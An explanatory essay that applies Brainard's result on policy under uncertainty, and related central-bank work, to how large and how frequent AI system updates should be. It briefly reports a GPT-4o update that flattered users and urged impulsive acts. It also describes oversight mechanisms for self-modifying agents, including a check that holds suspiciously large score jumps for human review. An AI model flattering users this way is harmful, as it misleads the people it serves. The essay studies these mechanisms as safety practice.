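# How fast an AI system should change its own policy when it is unclear where harm begins

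## The decision and its parts

Central banks set interest rates without knowing exactly how much the rates will affect inflation or employment. In 1967 the economist William Brainard showed that, under certain conditions, a policymaker in this position should do less than one who knows the effect. Other economists have since found conditions that call for doing more, and central bankers still debate the question. In 2026 Sanjay Malhotra, governor of the Reserve Bank of India, invoked Brainard's principle to defend a cautious response to an energy shock, according to Basis Point Insight's *Hasn’t Central Banking Moved Beyond Brainard?* (2026).

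Companies that run AI systems face a similar problem. They change systems that people already use, and they can predict the effects only roughly. Some systems also change themselves. In both cases, someone has to decide how large a change should be and how soon the next one should follow.

### An assistant with a fault

Suppose a company runs an AI assistant that too often agrees when a user insists on something false. On the company's test for this, zero is the behaviour it wants, a positive score means too much agreement, and a negative score means too much contradiction. The assistant scores 10. Further training on corrected conversations would lower the score, and the company can choose how much to apply.

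The company's average estimate is that each unit of training will take off one point, but the true figure could be as low as 0.4 or as high as 1.6. Nobody knows at what strength the training will begin to damage other behaviour, for instance by making the assistant dispute instructions it should follow. Meanwhile, people are using the assistant every day with the fault still present.

Updates to AI systems have caused damage that their makers did not intend. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, more eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, fed their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it.

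A repair can fix one failure and still do harm elsewhere. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) describes an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, that proposes lasting changes to its own behaviour after a failure. A separate program replays earlier cases before it accepts a change. Of the 383 changes it rejected because of these replays, 211 had improved the original failure but made some protected behaviour worse. A check on the original failure alone would have let all 211 through. The figure does not give the overall rate of such damage, because it covers only rejected changes and each round of checks looked at no more than two protected cases.

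### Policies and the three AI decisions

A central bank's policy is the setting of its instrument. In *Policymaking under uncertainty*, a 2009 article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Barlevy represents this setting as one number, such as a short-term interest rate, and what the bank wants to control, such as inflation, as another.

An AI system's policy is the rule that maps situations to actions. In *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control* (Zhou, Li and Zhu, 2026), that rule assigns each patient one of two treatments. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition that also fits a language model, whose policy is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible answers to each prompt.

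Three decisions about AI raise the question of pace. One is how much a system may modify itself. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent that can rewrite its own prompts, tools and memory. The agent proposes one edit at a time, touching at most 12 files, and a part of the program that it cannot alter tests each edit before it takes effect. An edit that raises the agent's test score by more than 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, waits for a person to review it, presumably because such a large jump may come from a flaw in the scoring.

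Another decision is how fast to retrain a model on its users' reactions. Cursor, a company that makes programming software, retrains its coding model Composer this way. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, report that the company can release a new version as often as every five hours. It tests each version first, since retraining may have made the model worse in unexpected ways.

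Another decision is how fast to expand a system's use. The company may offer the assistant to ten times as many people without changing the assistant's policy. It then changes only the scale of use, much as a central bank changes its interest rate. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) analyse this choice in *Technology Speed Limits*. The company learns about harms from a wider release, but may commit itself to a dangerous technology. It can also learn something by waiting at a fixed scale, but this delays the benefits.

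### Step and pace

A step is one change of policy, or of scale in the case of expansion. Pace is the amount of change per unit of time, so it depends on both the size and the frequency of the steps. Four steps of 2 units in a month amount to the same pace as one step of 8 units.

A central bank can easily measure a step, such as a rate change from 4 percent to 4.25 percent. AI developers have no agreed way to measure one. Prinster and colleagues limit how many times more likely any action can become under the new policy than it was under the old one. Ganesan's system limits the number of files in an edit. These measures can disagree, since a one-line change to an assistant's standing instructions touches a single file but can alter every conversation it has. Anyone who recommends small steps for AI therefore has to specify which measure should be kept small.

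### Four ways to go slowly

"Go slowly" can mean at least four things, and a good argument for one of them may do nothing for the others.

The company could aim to correct only about half of the fault, by applying 5 units of training where 10 would be needed on average. Doing less in total than one would if the effect of the action were known is called attenuation, and it is the approach that follows from Brainard's result.

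Or the company could still aim for 10 units but apply them in five steps of 2, which is gradualism. Economists often use that word for attenuation as well, and Barlevy does so, but attenuation leaves part of the fault in place permanently, whereas gradualism removes that part later. Gradualism also depends on somebody checking the results between steps and being willing to stop, because otherwise the five steps end in the same place as one step of 10.

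How long to wait between steps is a separate part of the decision. If some harms take weeks to appear, a company that updates monthly is more likely to see them before its next update than one that updates daily. Zhou and colleagues' model shows another benefit of waiting, which is that a candidate that has had longer to learn from new data is less likely to be worse than the version it replaces. The drawback is that users keep the older version in the meantime.

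Finally, the company could keep the size and timing of its steps the same and test each one more thoroughly. This works only for harms that the tests can detect. Even if every change passes, the combined changes may not be safe. In the experiments in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, performance declined as changes accumulated, although each change had passed its own test.

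### Two kinds of ignorance

Not knowing how strongly an action works is different from not knowing where harm begins. If the company learned that every unit of training lowers the score by exactly one point, it could bring the score to zero with 10 units but might still do damage, because harm might start at 7 units. If it instead knew that there was no danger below 20 units, it could apply 10 without crossing that line, but it still could not tell whether they would leave the assistant too agreeable or too contrary.

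The company also learns about strength and the harmful point in different ways. It learns something about strength from any step large enough to measure, since it can compare scores before and after. A safe step shows only that the harmful point lies further on. Brainard's problem is separate from the question of how much small steps help in approaching an unknown threshold.

Uncertainty about what a policy instrument does is easy to confuse with uncertainty about where harm begins. A Banque de France article on cautious policy quotes Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, as saying that "in a dark room you move with tiny steps". The article offers the remark as the spirit of Brainard's argument, while noting that the argument concerns only the first kind of uncertainty. The remark fits the second kind better, because a person in a dark room knows quite well how long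 their steps are but doesn't know where the furniture is.

### Putting a number on a miss

To compare choices, economists need a measure of how bad it is to miss the target. The usual one is squared loss, which is the size of the miss multiplied by itself. If the assistant ends up 2 points from its target, the loss is 4. If it ends up 8 points away, the loss is 64, so a miss four times as large counts sixteen times as much.

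The company has to choose an update before it knows what the miss will be, so it uses the expected loss, which is the average of the possible losses weighted by their probabilities. Suppose each unit of an update removes either 0.4 or 1.6 points, with equal probability. An update of 5 units then removes either 2 or 8 points, leaving a score of 8 or 2. The losses are 64 and 4, so the expected loss is 34.

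That number is the sum of two parts. The first is the square of the average score after the update, which is 5 squared, or 25. The second is the variance, which measures how widely the outcomes scatter around their average. Each possible outcome lies 3 points from the average, so the variance is 3 squared, or 9.

expected loss = (average miss)² + variance = 25 + 9 = 34

An update that was certain to leave the score at 5 would have a loss of only 25. The uncertainty costs the other 9.

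Squared loss is convenient, but it treats a miss in either direction as equally bad and rises smoothly with the size of the miss. Harm from an AI system may not follow either pattern. For example, an assistant that is slightly too agreeable may be a nuisance, while one that disputes a user's correct account of an allergy could be dangerous. If harm begins abruptly at a threshold, the loss jumps there, and a squared term cannot represent that jump.

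### Undoing a step, seeing the harm, and the cost of doing nothing

A step is reversible if one can return to the earlier policy and doing so removes the step's effects. By that standard, most AI updates are only partly reversible. OpenAI could restore an earlier version of GPT-4o, but it could not undo what people had done on the faulty version's advice. Reversibility also determines how useful it is to learn from experience. The economist Joshua Gans argues that some harms of AI are hard to assess without real use, so slowing its introduction makes little sense. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* explains that this argument weakens if the introduction cannot be reversed, because people may then learn about the harms too late to act. Koh and Sanguanmoo model this irreversible case, in which the scale of a technology can never go down.

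The second feature is how soon harm shows. Composer's users usually respond within an hour of a suggested edit, though Jackson and colleagues expect this delay to grow as the model takes on longer tasks. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for a side effect that becomes visible only after enough time has passed, in which case a wider release would not reveal it any sooner.

Doing nothing also causes harm, which can be large enough to reverse the case for going slowly. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the danger from each month a model is in use from the danger that comes with each unit of progress. Spreading the same progress over more months increases the total danger from use and leaves the danger per unit of progress unchanged. The faulty assistant is a small example. If most of the harm comes from the version people are already using, each week of extra caution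 about the repair adds another week of that harm.

### From central banks to AI

Economists proved their results about policy under uncertainty for settings other than AI. In Brainard's basic model, one instrument has a linear effect on one target, and the policymaker knows the probabilities. An AI update changes many behaviours at once, and often nobody can put a probability on the damage. Barlevy warns that even in economics, people sometimes misleadingly cite Brainard's result as a general rule for any kind of uncertainty. The results may still carry over to AI, but the premises of that argument need checking separately for self-modification, retraining and expansion.

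As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct application of Brainard's result to AI. The closest work on step size is by Prinster and colleagues, who ask how much change in behaviour is too much. The user sets a tolerable level of risk, and their method uses records from a policy already known to be safe to find the boldest new policy within that limit. The result is often a compromise between the old policy and the new one, which looks much like attenuation. But it comes from a fixed limit on risk, whereas Brainard's attenuation comes from weighing the average miss against the variance. Zhou and colleagues address when to update and leave the strength of each update to the training process.

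In *The Explosion Afraid of Itself*, Buteau (2026) concludes that when an agent considers changing how it perceives the world, its uncertainty about its successor grows at least with the square of the size of the change. That size is the distance between the original and final versions, whatever the route. If the result held for real systems, it would favour a smaller total change, and dividing the same total into small steps would not help. However, the proof concerns agents built on active inference, a theory in which a system chooses actions to reduce uncertainty and obtain the observations it prefers. Buteau says that contemporary deep learning lacks the properties the proof needs.

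One direct borrowing from finance comes from bank regulation rather than monetary policy. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) adapts mechanisms from Basel III, the international rules on bank safety, including buffers that tighten when AI capabilities advance quickly. Gan comes closer to Brainard's kind of uncertainty, because the main unknown in Gan's model is how much protection a given amount of safety research will provide. But Gan looks for guarantees that hold even at the lowest research productivity a regulator cannot rule out, while Brainard's policymaker minimises the expected loss, so the two approaches can lead to different actions given the same facts.

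## Why an uncertain effect argues for a smaller action

Brainard derived the case for a smaller action in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy* (1967). His few lines of algebra show which kinds of uncertainty justify doing less and which make no difference.

### The calculation

Barlevy writes the problem in a form that also fits the assistant that agrees too much. Let x be the assistant's score before the update, y its score afterwards and r the amount of training. Each unit of training takes off k points on average, but the true figure is k + e, where e is an unknown error that averages zero. Another unknown, u, also averages zero and covers everything else that moves the score in the meantime, such as a change in what users talk about. Then

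y = x − (k + e)r + u

The company wants y to be zero and has to choose r before it knows e or u. Its expected loss is again the square of the average miss plus the variance. The average miss is x − kr. If e and u are unrelated, the variance is s²r² + V. The first term comes from the error in strength, e, which has variance s² and is multiplied by the amount of training, r. The second term, V, is the variance of the outside disturbance, u.

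expected loss = (x − kr)² + s²r² + V

A little more training shrinks the average miss but adds variance. At the best r these two effects are equal, so k(x − kr) = s²r, which gives

r = x/(k + s²/k)

If the company knows the strength exactly, s is zero and the formula gives the full correction, x/k. Any uncertainty about the strength increases the denominator, which makes the best action smaller.

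To put numbers on this, count the whole fault as 1 and let one unit of training remove it on average, so that x and k are both 1. Let s be 0.5. Leaving out the constant V, the expected losses are:

| Training (r) | Average miss, squared | Variance from e | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1.2 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

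The full correction removes the whole fault on average but still has a loss of 0.25. Brainard's amount is 0.8 of the full correction, which leaves a fifth of the fault on average but lowers the loss to 0.20.

The advantage of doing slightly less is clearest near the full correction. If the company cuts r from 1 to 0.99, the squared average miss rises by only 0.0001, while the variance falls by about 0.005, roughly fifty times as much. As the company cuts further, the squared miss rises faster, and at 0.8 a small further cut raises it by as much as it lowers the variance. The company can also cut too much, since applying 0.6 units is as bad as applying 1, and doing nothing is five times as bad as applying 0.8.

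### How much less

The best share of the full correction to apply depends only on v, the standard deviation s divided by the average effect k. Martin (1999), in *Caution and gradualism in monetary policy under uncertainty*, writes this share as 1/(1 + v²). If v is 0.1, the share is 99 percent, so the uncertainty hardly changes the best action. If v is 0.5, the share is 80 percent.

Doing half of what seems necessary, a common idea of caution, is right when the standard deviation of the effect is as large as its average. If the errors follow a bell curve, a company with that much uncertainty faces about a one-in-six chance that its training will make the fault worse. Most developers would presumably run another experiment first.

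In the earlier example, each unit removed either 0.4 or 1.6 points with equal probability, so the effect per unit has a standard deviation of 0.6. For a fault of 10 points, the best amount is about 7.4 units. Its expected loss is about 26.5, compared with 34 for the 5 units tried earlier and 36 for all 10.

### Uncertainty that makes no difference

V appears in the expected loss but not in the formula for r. Training less does not reduce how much outside events move the score, so even a large risk from them is no reason for the company to train less. Economists call this uncertainty additive, because u is added to the outcome, and they call uncertainty about e multiplicative, because the action multiplies e.

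Martin traces the principle of certainty equivalence to the economists Herbert Simon and Henri Theil, who showed in the 1950s that a policymaker facing only additive uncertainty can act as though the best forecast were certain. Brainard showed that the principle fails when the effect of the action is itself uncertain.

An unreliable measurement of the fault can also justify a smaller correction, but this differs from attenuation because the company still corrects the whole fault it estimates. Bernanke (2004), then a Federal Reserve governor, noted in *Gradualism* that policymakers should generally respond less strongly to noisier data. Suppose the assistant's fault score of 10 comes from a handful of test conversations, and past faults have usually been smaller. The company's best estimate of the true score may then be 7, and it should correct a fault of 7 in full. Testing the current assistant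 on more conversations would improve that estimate, but it wouldn't show how strongly the training works.

### When the same reasoning favours doing more

So far e and u have been unrelated. Brainard also worked out what happens when they move together. If their covariance is c, the variance changes by −2cr and the best action becomes

r = (kx + c)/(k² + s²)

Suppose V is 1 and c is 0.4. The best amount of training is then 1.12 units, more than the full correction. A positive c means that training tends to be unusually strong when outside events push the score up, so extra training works partly as insurance against those events. In this example, the best amount exceeds the full correction whenever c is above 0.25, because the insurance then outweighs the variance that the extra training adds. With c at 0.4, the cautious choice of 0.8 units has an expected loss of 0.56, compared with 0.43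 for 1.12 units. If c were −0.4, the best amount would drop to 0.48 units.

Either case could arise for an assistant. Flattery might be worst in emotional conversations, and the company might have trained mostly on corrected examples of those. A month with more emotional conversations would then have both more flattery and a stronger training effect, so c would be positive. But if flattery grew in very long conversations, where the training had less effect, c would be negative. A company that knows only the average effect and its standard deviation therefore cannot be sure that Brainard's reasoning favours doing less.

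### One smaller step or several

Brainard's basic model contains a single decision, so it gives no reason to split a correction into steps. If e is a fixed property of the training, four batches of 0.2 units with no checks in between have the same effect as one batch of 0.8. If each batch had its own independent error, some of the errors would cancel and splitting would help even without checks. But a developer who draws every batch from the same flawed set of conversations cannot count on the errors being independent.

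Checking between steps can make a large difference. Suppose the strength is either 0.5 or 1.5, with equal probability, and nothing else moves the score. After 0.8 units the score is either 0.6 or −0.2, so the company knows whether the training is weak or strong. In the weak case it applies another 1.2 units, and in the strong case it reverses about 0.13 units, if it can. Either way the score ends at zero. The net total is 2 units in the weak case and about 0.67 in the strong one, an average of 1.33. A company that goes gradually therefore applies more training on average than one that makes the full correction at once.

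Real results are noisier, and one step would rarely resolve the uncertainty. Sack, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, modelled a central bank that becomes less sure of its policy's effect as it moves the interest rate away from its previous level. In Sack's model, gradual adjustment is best while the bank is learning, but a period of active rate changes can justify bolder policy later because the bank learns more from it. A company that takes very small steps may learn little from them, since their effects can be too small to distinguish from everything else that moves the score.

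In Martin's model, several steps can make sense even if the central bank never learns more about the strength of its instrument. The strength varies from period to period, but the bank sees how much inflation remains before it moves again. With v at 0.5, it offsets 80 percent of the remaining deviation each time. If the deviation persists fully until policy removes it, the moves are 0.8, 0.16, 0.032 and so on, adding up to the full correction. Martin calls this "gradualism without caution", where caution means a smaller total response. If half of any remaining deviation disappeared by itself each period, the total would be about 89 percent of the full correction.

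A fault built into a model seems unlikely to fade, so the case of full persistence fits better. If the company can return to the fault as often as it likes, and later steps work about as well as early ones, it should expect to remove nearly all of the fault eventually. Brainard's formula then gives the size of the first step. Permanently leaving a fifth of the fault makes sense only if the company has a single attempt or if further attempts aren't worthwhile.

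### How central bankers have used the result

Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, made Brainard's result well known among central bankers. Econlib's *The Hulk's Hands* (2013) quotes Blinder's summary: estimate how much tightening or loosening would get policy right, and "Then do less." This summary describes attenuation but omits the conditions it depends on.

In *The Strategy of Monetary Policy*, a speech he gave as vice chairman, Blinder (1995) advised policymakers to act early, on imperfect forecasts, and to keep the action moderate. He told them "Don't oversteer the ship" but rejected waiting until inflation or unemployment visibly rose. By then it would be too late, because interest rates take one to two years to have a large effect on output and two to three to have one on inflation.

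Other central bankers have described the principle in ways that shift from attenuation to gradualism. Powell (2018), in *Monetary Policy in a Changing Economy*, compared it to starting with "a somewhat smaller dose" of a medicine whose potency is unclear. A patient who starts with a small dose can take more later. Bernanke's golfer, who has an unfamiliar putter, plays a series of short putts to avoid sending the ball far past the hole, but the ball still has to reach it. Malhotra (2026), in *Reserve Bank of India's role in India's growth and navigating global challenges*, stated Brainard's principle correctly and then added that "this is the policy of gradualism".

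Small steps can have causes other than uncertainty about the instrument. The Federal Reserve cut its interest rate by 5.5 percentage points in thirteen steps between January 2001 and June 2003. Bernanke gives two other reasons a central bank might move this way: a predictable series of steps gives it more influence over long-term interest rates, and slow changes put less strain on banks and borrowers. Neither reason obviously applies to repairing an assistant. Bernanke also reports the economist Glenn Rudebusch's view that rates move slowly mainly because the economy does, though later studies found that deliberate gradualism also plays a part.

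Central bankers also cite Brainard when discussing uncertainty that the formula leaves out. In the late 1990s Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, repeatedly persuaded colleagues to wait one more meeting before raising rates. Jefferson (2024), in *Economic Uncertainty and the Evolution of Monetary Policymaking*, describes this as an implicit use of Brainard's logic. Yet Powell's account of the same episode focuses on doubt about how low unemployment could go before inflation rose. In Brainard's basic model, such doubt about the state of the economy does not justify a weaker response. Greenspan's patience is easier to explain by a different estimate of where the economy stood and the chance to learn more by the next meeting.

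Powell and Jefferson both say the principle has exceptions. Powell says it is "not a universal truth" and names two situations in which doing too little is worse than doing too much: when policymakers are trying to prevent a severe event such as a financial crisis, and when people begin to lose confidence that inflation will return to normal. Jefferson concludes that high uncertainty calls for quick action in some circumstances and caution in others. For instance, uncertainty about how long inflation will persist tends to favour a stronger response.

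### Whether an AI update meets the conditions

In Brainard's basic model, doing nothing adds no uncertainty, because the variance from e disappears when r is zero. This fits an agent considering an edit to itself if the unedited version has a long record, but it fits less well where change is routine. Suppose a company has trained many assistants with 1.5 units and knows precisely what that amount does, so its uncertainty grows with the distance from 1.5 instead of from zero. With the other numbers unchanged, the best amount is 1.1 units, again more than the full correction. The best choice therefore moves towards whatever the company understands best, which need not be inaction. Cursor retrains its coding model so often that it may know less about leaving one version alone for a month than about making another routine update.

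Brainard's case for a smaller action can also be stronger when large actions are less familiar than small ones. Econlib points out that experts have often seen interest rates move by half a percentage point but have rarely seen a rich country cut them by 8 points in a year. If a developer has similarly measured many light updates and few heavy ones, s rises with r, and the best action is smaller than the formula with a constant s would give.

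The argument also requires a smooth loss. Martin defends squared loss because it approximates many other loss functions, but the approximation fails where the loss jumps. Suppose the assistant is acceptable only if its final score is within 0.3 of zero, and the training strength is again 0.5 or 1.5. The full correction leaves a score of 0.5 or −0.5, so it always fails. An update of 0.8 units succeeds if the training is strong, and one of 1.6 units succeeds if it is weak. These two updates are equally good, and the full correction, which lies between them in size, is worse than either.

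People may also respond to the policy itself. The Banque de France article presents work by Dupraz and colleagues in which firms expect the central bank to attenuate its response, so they foresee higher inflation and raise their prices. In the extreme case, the bank raises interest rates as much as it would have without attenuation, and inflation is further from its target. Something similar could happen if people who attack an AI system learned that every repair leaves part of a weakness open. Ordinary users probably don't adapt to the company's repair habits, so this objection is weaker for a fault like flattery.

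Finally, the company has to know the direction of the training's average effect. If k is zero, the formula gives no training. The company may be fairly confident about the fault it is trying to repair, but an update also changes other behaviours, often in directions nobody can predict. This happened with many of the self-healing agent's rejected repairs.

The same algebra can include such side effects. Suppose the update also affects twenty other behaviours that are currently on target. A unit of training has an average effect of zero on each, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If a miss on any of them matters as much as a miss on the original fault, and outside disturbances to them are unrelated to the training's effects, they add 20 × 0.1², or 0.2, to s². This lowers the best amount of training from 0.8 units to about 0.69. These numbers are invented, and nobody appears to have published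 such an estimate for a real system. A developer could start estimating these side effects by recording how far past updates of different sizes moved behaviours they were not meant to change.

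## When uncertainty argues for a larger or earlier action

Brainard's formula favours a smaller action because the risk grows with the size of the action. In some problems the risk grows instead with the amount left undone, so uncertainty favours doing more. Guglielminetti, Lin and Tiseno (2025) review such cases in *The many shades of uncertainty and monetary policy* and conclude that uncertainty may call for either a more forceful or a more cautious response, depending on its source.

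A policymaker may have reason to do more because nobody knows how long a problem will last, because a larger action reveals more about its effect, or because other people behave differently when they expect a timid response. Each reason applies to an AI system only if the system has the features that give rise to it.

### A problem of unknown duration

When inflation rises, part of the rise usually carries over into the next period. The size of that part, called inflation persistence, is hard to estimate. In *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Inflation Persistence*, Brandao-Marques, Meeks and Nguyen (2024) worked out how persistent professional forecasters believed euro-area inflation to be. At the end of 2022, the forecasters' views ranged from no persistence to very high persistence.

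Uncertainty about how persistent inflation is can justify a stronger policy response. *Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation* (Pinkwart, 2010) traces this result to *Optimal monetary policy with uncertainty* (Craine, 1979), which used a model with a single target. *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters* (Söderström, 2002) confirmed it in a model where interest rates affect output first, and output then affects inflation.

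A two-period version shows why. Let x be the deviation from target, r the action and k its effect, which the bank knows. The action leaves a deviation of x − kr, which is multiplied by p + n in the next period, where p is the average persistence and n is an unknown error that averages zero. Unlike in the previous section, v is now the variance of n, and c sets the cost of acting, cr². For a central bank, that cost might be the output lost to higher interest rates.

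expected loss = (x − kr)² + (p² + v)(x − kr)² + cr²

The loss is smallest when

r = k(1 + p² + v)x / (k²(1 + p² + v) + c)

This r rises with v because the variance multiplies the square of what remains, so the bank reduces its risk by acting more strongly to leave less. In Brainard's problem, a smaller action reduces the risk because the variance multiplies the square of the action itself.

With k and c both 1 and p at 0.5, the best actions are:

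| v | Two periods | Many periods, no further action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56x | 0.57x |
| 0.25 | 0.60x | 0.67x |
| 0.50 | 0.64x | 0.80x |
| 0.75 | 0.67x | 1.00x |
| 1.00 | 0.69x | 1.00x |

The effect is modest over two periods. Even at v = 1, where the deviation could easily grow by half or change sign, the best action rises only from 0.56x to 0.69x. The last column extends the horizon indefinitely, counts later losses in full and lets persistence take a new value each period. At v = 0.75 the deviation still halves each period on average, but the expected squared deviation never shrinks, because squaring gives more weight to the occasional periods of growth. Only a full correction then stops the expected loss from accumulating.

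A bank that can act again later has less need to act now. If it can respond in the second period at the same cost, the best first action rises only from 0.53x to 0.62x as v goes from 0 to 1.

The result also holds only if acting is costly. If c is zero, the bank removes the whole deviation whatever v is, so uncertainty about persistence doesn't change its action. The same is true in Söderström's model, where a bank that cares only about inflation can ignore this uncertainty. Craine, however, had found that uncertainty strengthens the response even with only one target. Pinkwart attributes the disagreement to what persistence multiplies. In Söderström's model, it multiplies only the gap between inflation and the target. If it multiplies all of inflation, some uncertainty remains even when inflation is on target, so the bank keeps interest rates somewhat higher.

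Real policymakers are usually unsure about the strength of their action as well. Söderström found that uncertainty about the other parameters dampens the response. In the two-period example with v at 1, if the strength also has a standard deviation of 0.5, the best action is 0.59x, still slightly above the 0.56x that would be best if the bank knew everything. With a standard deviation of 0.8, the best action is 0.48x, so the combined uncertainty calls for a smaller action than certainty would.

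Doubt about persistence can even make a bank more cautious. *Monetary Policy and Uncertainty about the Natural Unemployment Rate* (Wieland, 2003) uses a model in which the uncertain number multiplies the gap between last period's inflation and the inflation people now expect. A forceful response widens that gap because people expect it to work, so it adds risk, as in Brainard's problem. Knowing that persistence is uncertain is therefore not enough to choose a response, and one also has to check whether the unknown number multiplies the remaining problem or the action. *Optimal discretionary policy and uncertainty about inflation persistence* reports that, in a model of the euro area, a stronger response may be best, depending on the bank's objective.

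In a simplified model by Brandao-Marques and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund, true persistence is either moderate (0.4) or high (0.8). A bank that assumes high persistence when it is moderate suffers a loss about 9 percent above the lowest achievable, while the opposite mistake raises the loss by 60 percent. If both percentages applied to losses of the same size, assuming high persistence would give the lower expected loss whenever the probability of high persistence was above about 13 percent. Losses are larger to begin with when persistence is high, so the threshold is lower still.

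They also simulated the choice facing the European Central Bank in early 2023. Under its usual rule, the bank's interest rate would have peaked at 3.7 percent, and inflation would still have been slightly above the 2 percent target in 2025. Under a rule designed for high persistence, the rate would have risen faster and peaked at 4.3 percent, and inflation would have reached the target before the end of 2024. The bank could then have started cutting in 2024 instead of holding its rate at the peak, so the simulation supports acting earlier as much as it supports acting more.

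In the simplified model, a bank that first assumed moderate persistence and discovered its mistake after five quarters had to raise rates sharply, and inflation still took much longer to come down. But these estimates do not directly test Söderström's result, because Brandao-Marques and colleagues choose the rule that avoids the worst outcome, while Söderström's bank minimises an average loss.

#### Faults that compound

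The argument applies to an AI system only if it has a fault whose harm lingers or grows at an unknown rate while the system stays in service. The assistant that agrees too much might meet this condition if the company retrains it on users' ratings. People who enjoy agreement rate it highly, the next version agrees more, and nobody knows how fast the fault will compound. A coding assistant that writes insecure programs might also meet it, because users copy the code into other software, and repairing the assistant later does not fix those copies. In either case, correcting the fault early and thoroughly leaves less of it to grow.

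By contrast, if nobody retrains a model and its fault will be the same next month, there is little doubt that the fault's persistence is close to 1. High persistence is itself a reason for a larger action. In the two-period example with v at zero, raising p from 0.5 to 1 raises the best action from 0.56x to 0.67x. Uncertainty adds nothing to this argument, which relies on persistence being known to be high.

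The analogy with central banks is weakest in the choice of actions, because a company can often restore an earlier version of its assistant, or restrict who uses the faulty one, and take its time preparing a repair. A central bank has no equivalent way to pause the economy. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update, for example, users returned to a version the company already knew. Uncertainty about how fast a fault will compound is a stronger reason to restore or restrict the assistant than to give it a large amount of new training whose side effects nobody has measured.

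### Acting to learn

When a central bank changes its interest rate, it also learns how the economy responds, and it learns more from a larger change. Brainard's calculation omits the value of this information because it includes only the loss from the current decision.

How much an action reveals is easy to work out if the errors follow a bell curve. Return to the assistant, with s² the variance of the training's strength and V the variance of outside disturbances to the score. After the company applies r units and measures the result, the variance of its estimate of the strength falls to

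remaining variance = s²V/(V + s²r²)

Let s be 0.5 and V be 0.25. Applying 0.4 units leaves 86 percent of the original variance. Brainard's amount, 0.8 units, leaves 61 percent, and the full correction of 1 unit leaves 50 percent. Going from 0.8 units to 1 raises the expected loss on the present fault from 0.20 to 0.25, excluding V. A company should not accept that increase for the sake of information if this is the only fault it has to repair, but it might if it expects to use the same kind of training on many later faults.

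Wieland calculated how far a central bank should go in this direction. The bank in the model does not know exactly how strongly unemployment affects inflation, and it revises its estimate as new figures arrive. Wieland compared three policies. A confident policy treats the current estimate as certain. A cautious policy follows Brainard and ignores learning. The best policy accounts for both the risk and the information, and Wieland had to find it by computer because no formula gives it.

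The best policy was more forceful than the cautious one but usually less forceful than the confident one. With one set of American estimates, when inflation is 2 percentage points above target, the best policy pushes unemployment 0.62 points higher than the cautious policy would, and the confident policy pushes it another 0.51 points higher. When inflation is 3 points above target, the two gaps are 0.72 and 0.99 points. Another set of estimates gives smaller gaps. Across these cases, the value of learning offsets between a third and slightly more than half of the attenuation implied by Brainard's argument.

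Wieland's exceptions arise when uncertainty is very high and inflation is close to its target, typically within one percentage point. The best policy is then more forceful than even the confident one. A bank far from its target learns a good deal from any sensible response, because the response is large. Close to the target, both simple policies barely move the interest rate, so the bank learns little. In the most extreme case, where the estimated effect is smaller than its own standard error, the best policy moves the rate even when inflation is exactly on target, which causes a miss now but gives the bank better control later.

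Other results suggest that such experiments should usually be small. Yetman, using a model fitted to Canada, found that the best amount of experimentation was small for plausible values. In some of the cases that Svensson and Williams (2008) examined, learning did not help at all, partly because the public learned along with the central bank. But ignoring the value of information is also risky. Wieland (1999), in *Monetary Policy, Parameter Uncertainty and Optimal Learning*, simulated the uncertainty that followed German reunification and found that a bank that treats learning and control as separate tasks can develop a persistent bias, because its mistaken beliefs lead it to actions that do not expose the mistake.

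#### Experiments on a copy

The learning argument applies to AI when a step today improves many later steps. This requires the system to stay somewhat stable, because knowing how a kind of training affects one assistant is less useful if the company soon replaces the underlying model with one that responds differently.

This argument also requires that the company have no easier way to learn, and here the comparison with central banks is poor. In the formula for the remaining variance, doubling r has the same effect as dividing V by four. A central bank can do little about V, since it has one economy and must wait for the next figures. For an AI company, much of V may come from testing too few conversations, in which case it can reduce V by running more tests. The company can also train several copies of the assistant with 2, 5, 10 and 20 units and compare them without releasing any. So the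 value of information is a good reason to experiment with large changes, but it rarely requires releasing them.

Applied literally to an assistant that already scores close to zero, Wieland's exception could mean disturbing good behaviour just to find out how the training works. Doing this to a copy uses some computing time, but it would be hard to defend doing it to the version that people rely on, particularly if some of the effects could not be undone.

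Copies are less informative about harms that arise only through long use, such as a gradual change in how much people trust the assistant's judgement. To learn about those harms, the company might have to give a stronger update to a small group of users. It would then also have to choose the group's size. A larger group can make up for a weaker update, because averaging over more people also reduces V.

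### When other people expect caution

The objection that firms anticipate a cautious central bank comes from Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver (2020), in *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy*. They start from Brainard's problem and add the inflation that people expected beforehand, which feeds into actual inflation through the prices firms set:

gap from target = shock + expected gap − (effect × change in interest rate)

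Suppose everyone expects a shock that will add 1 point to inflation. Raising the real interest rate (the rate minus expected inflation) by 1 point lowers inflation by 1 point on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. As in Brainard's problem, the bank then offsets 80 percent of whatever pressure it faces.

| Expected gap | Change in interest rate | Resulting gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
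| 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.24 |
| 0.24 | 0.992 | 0.248 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

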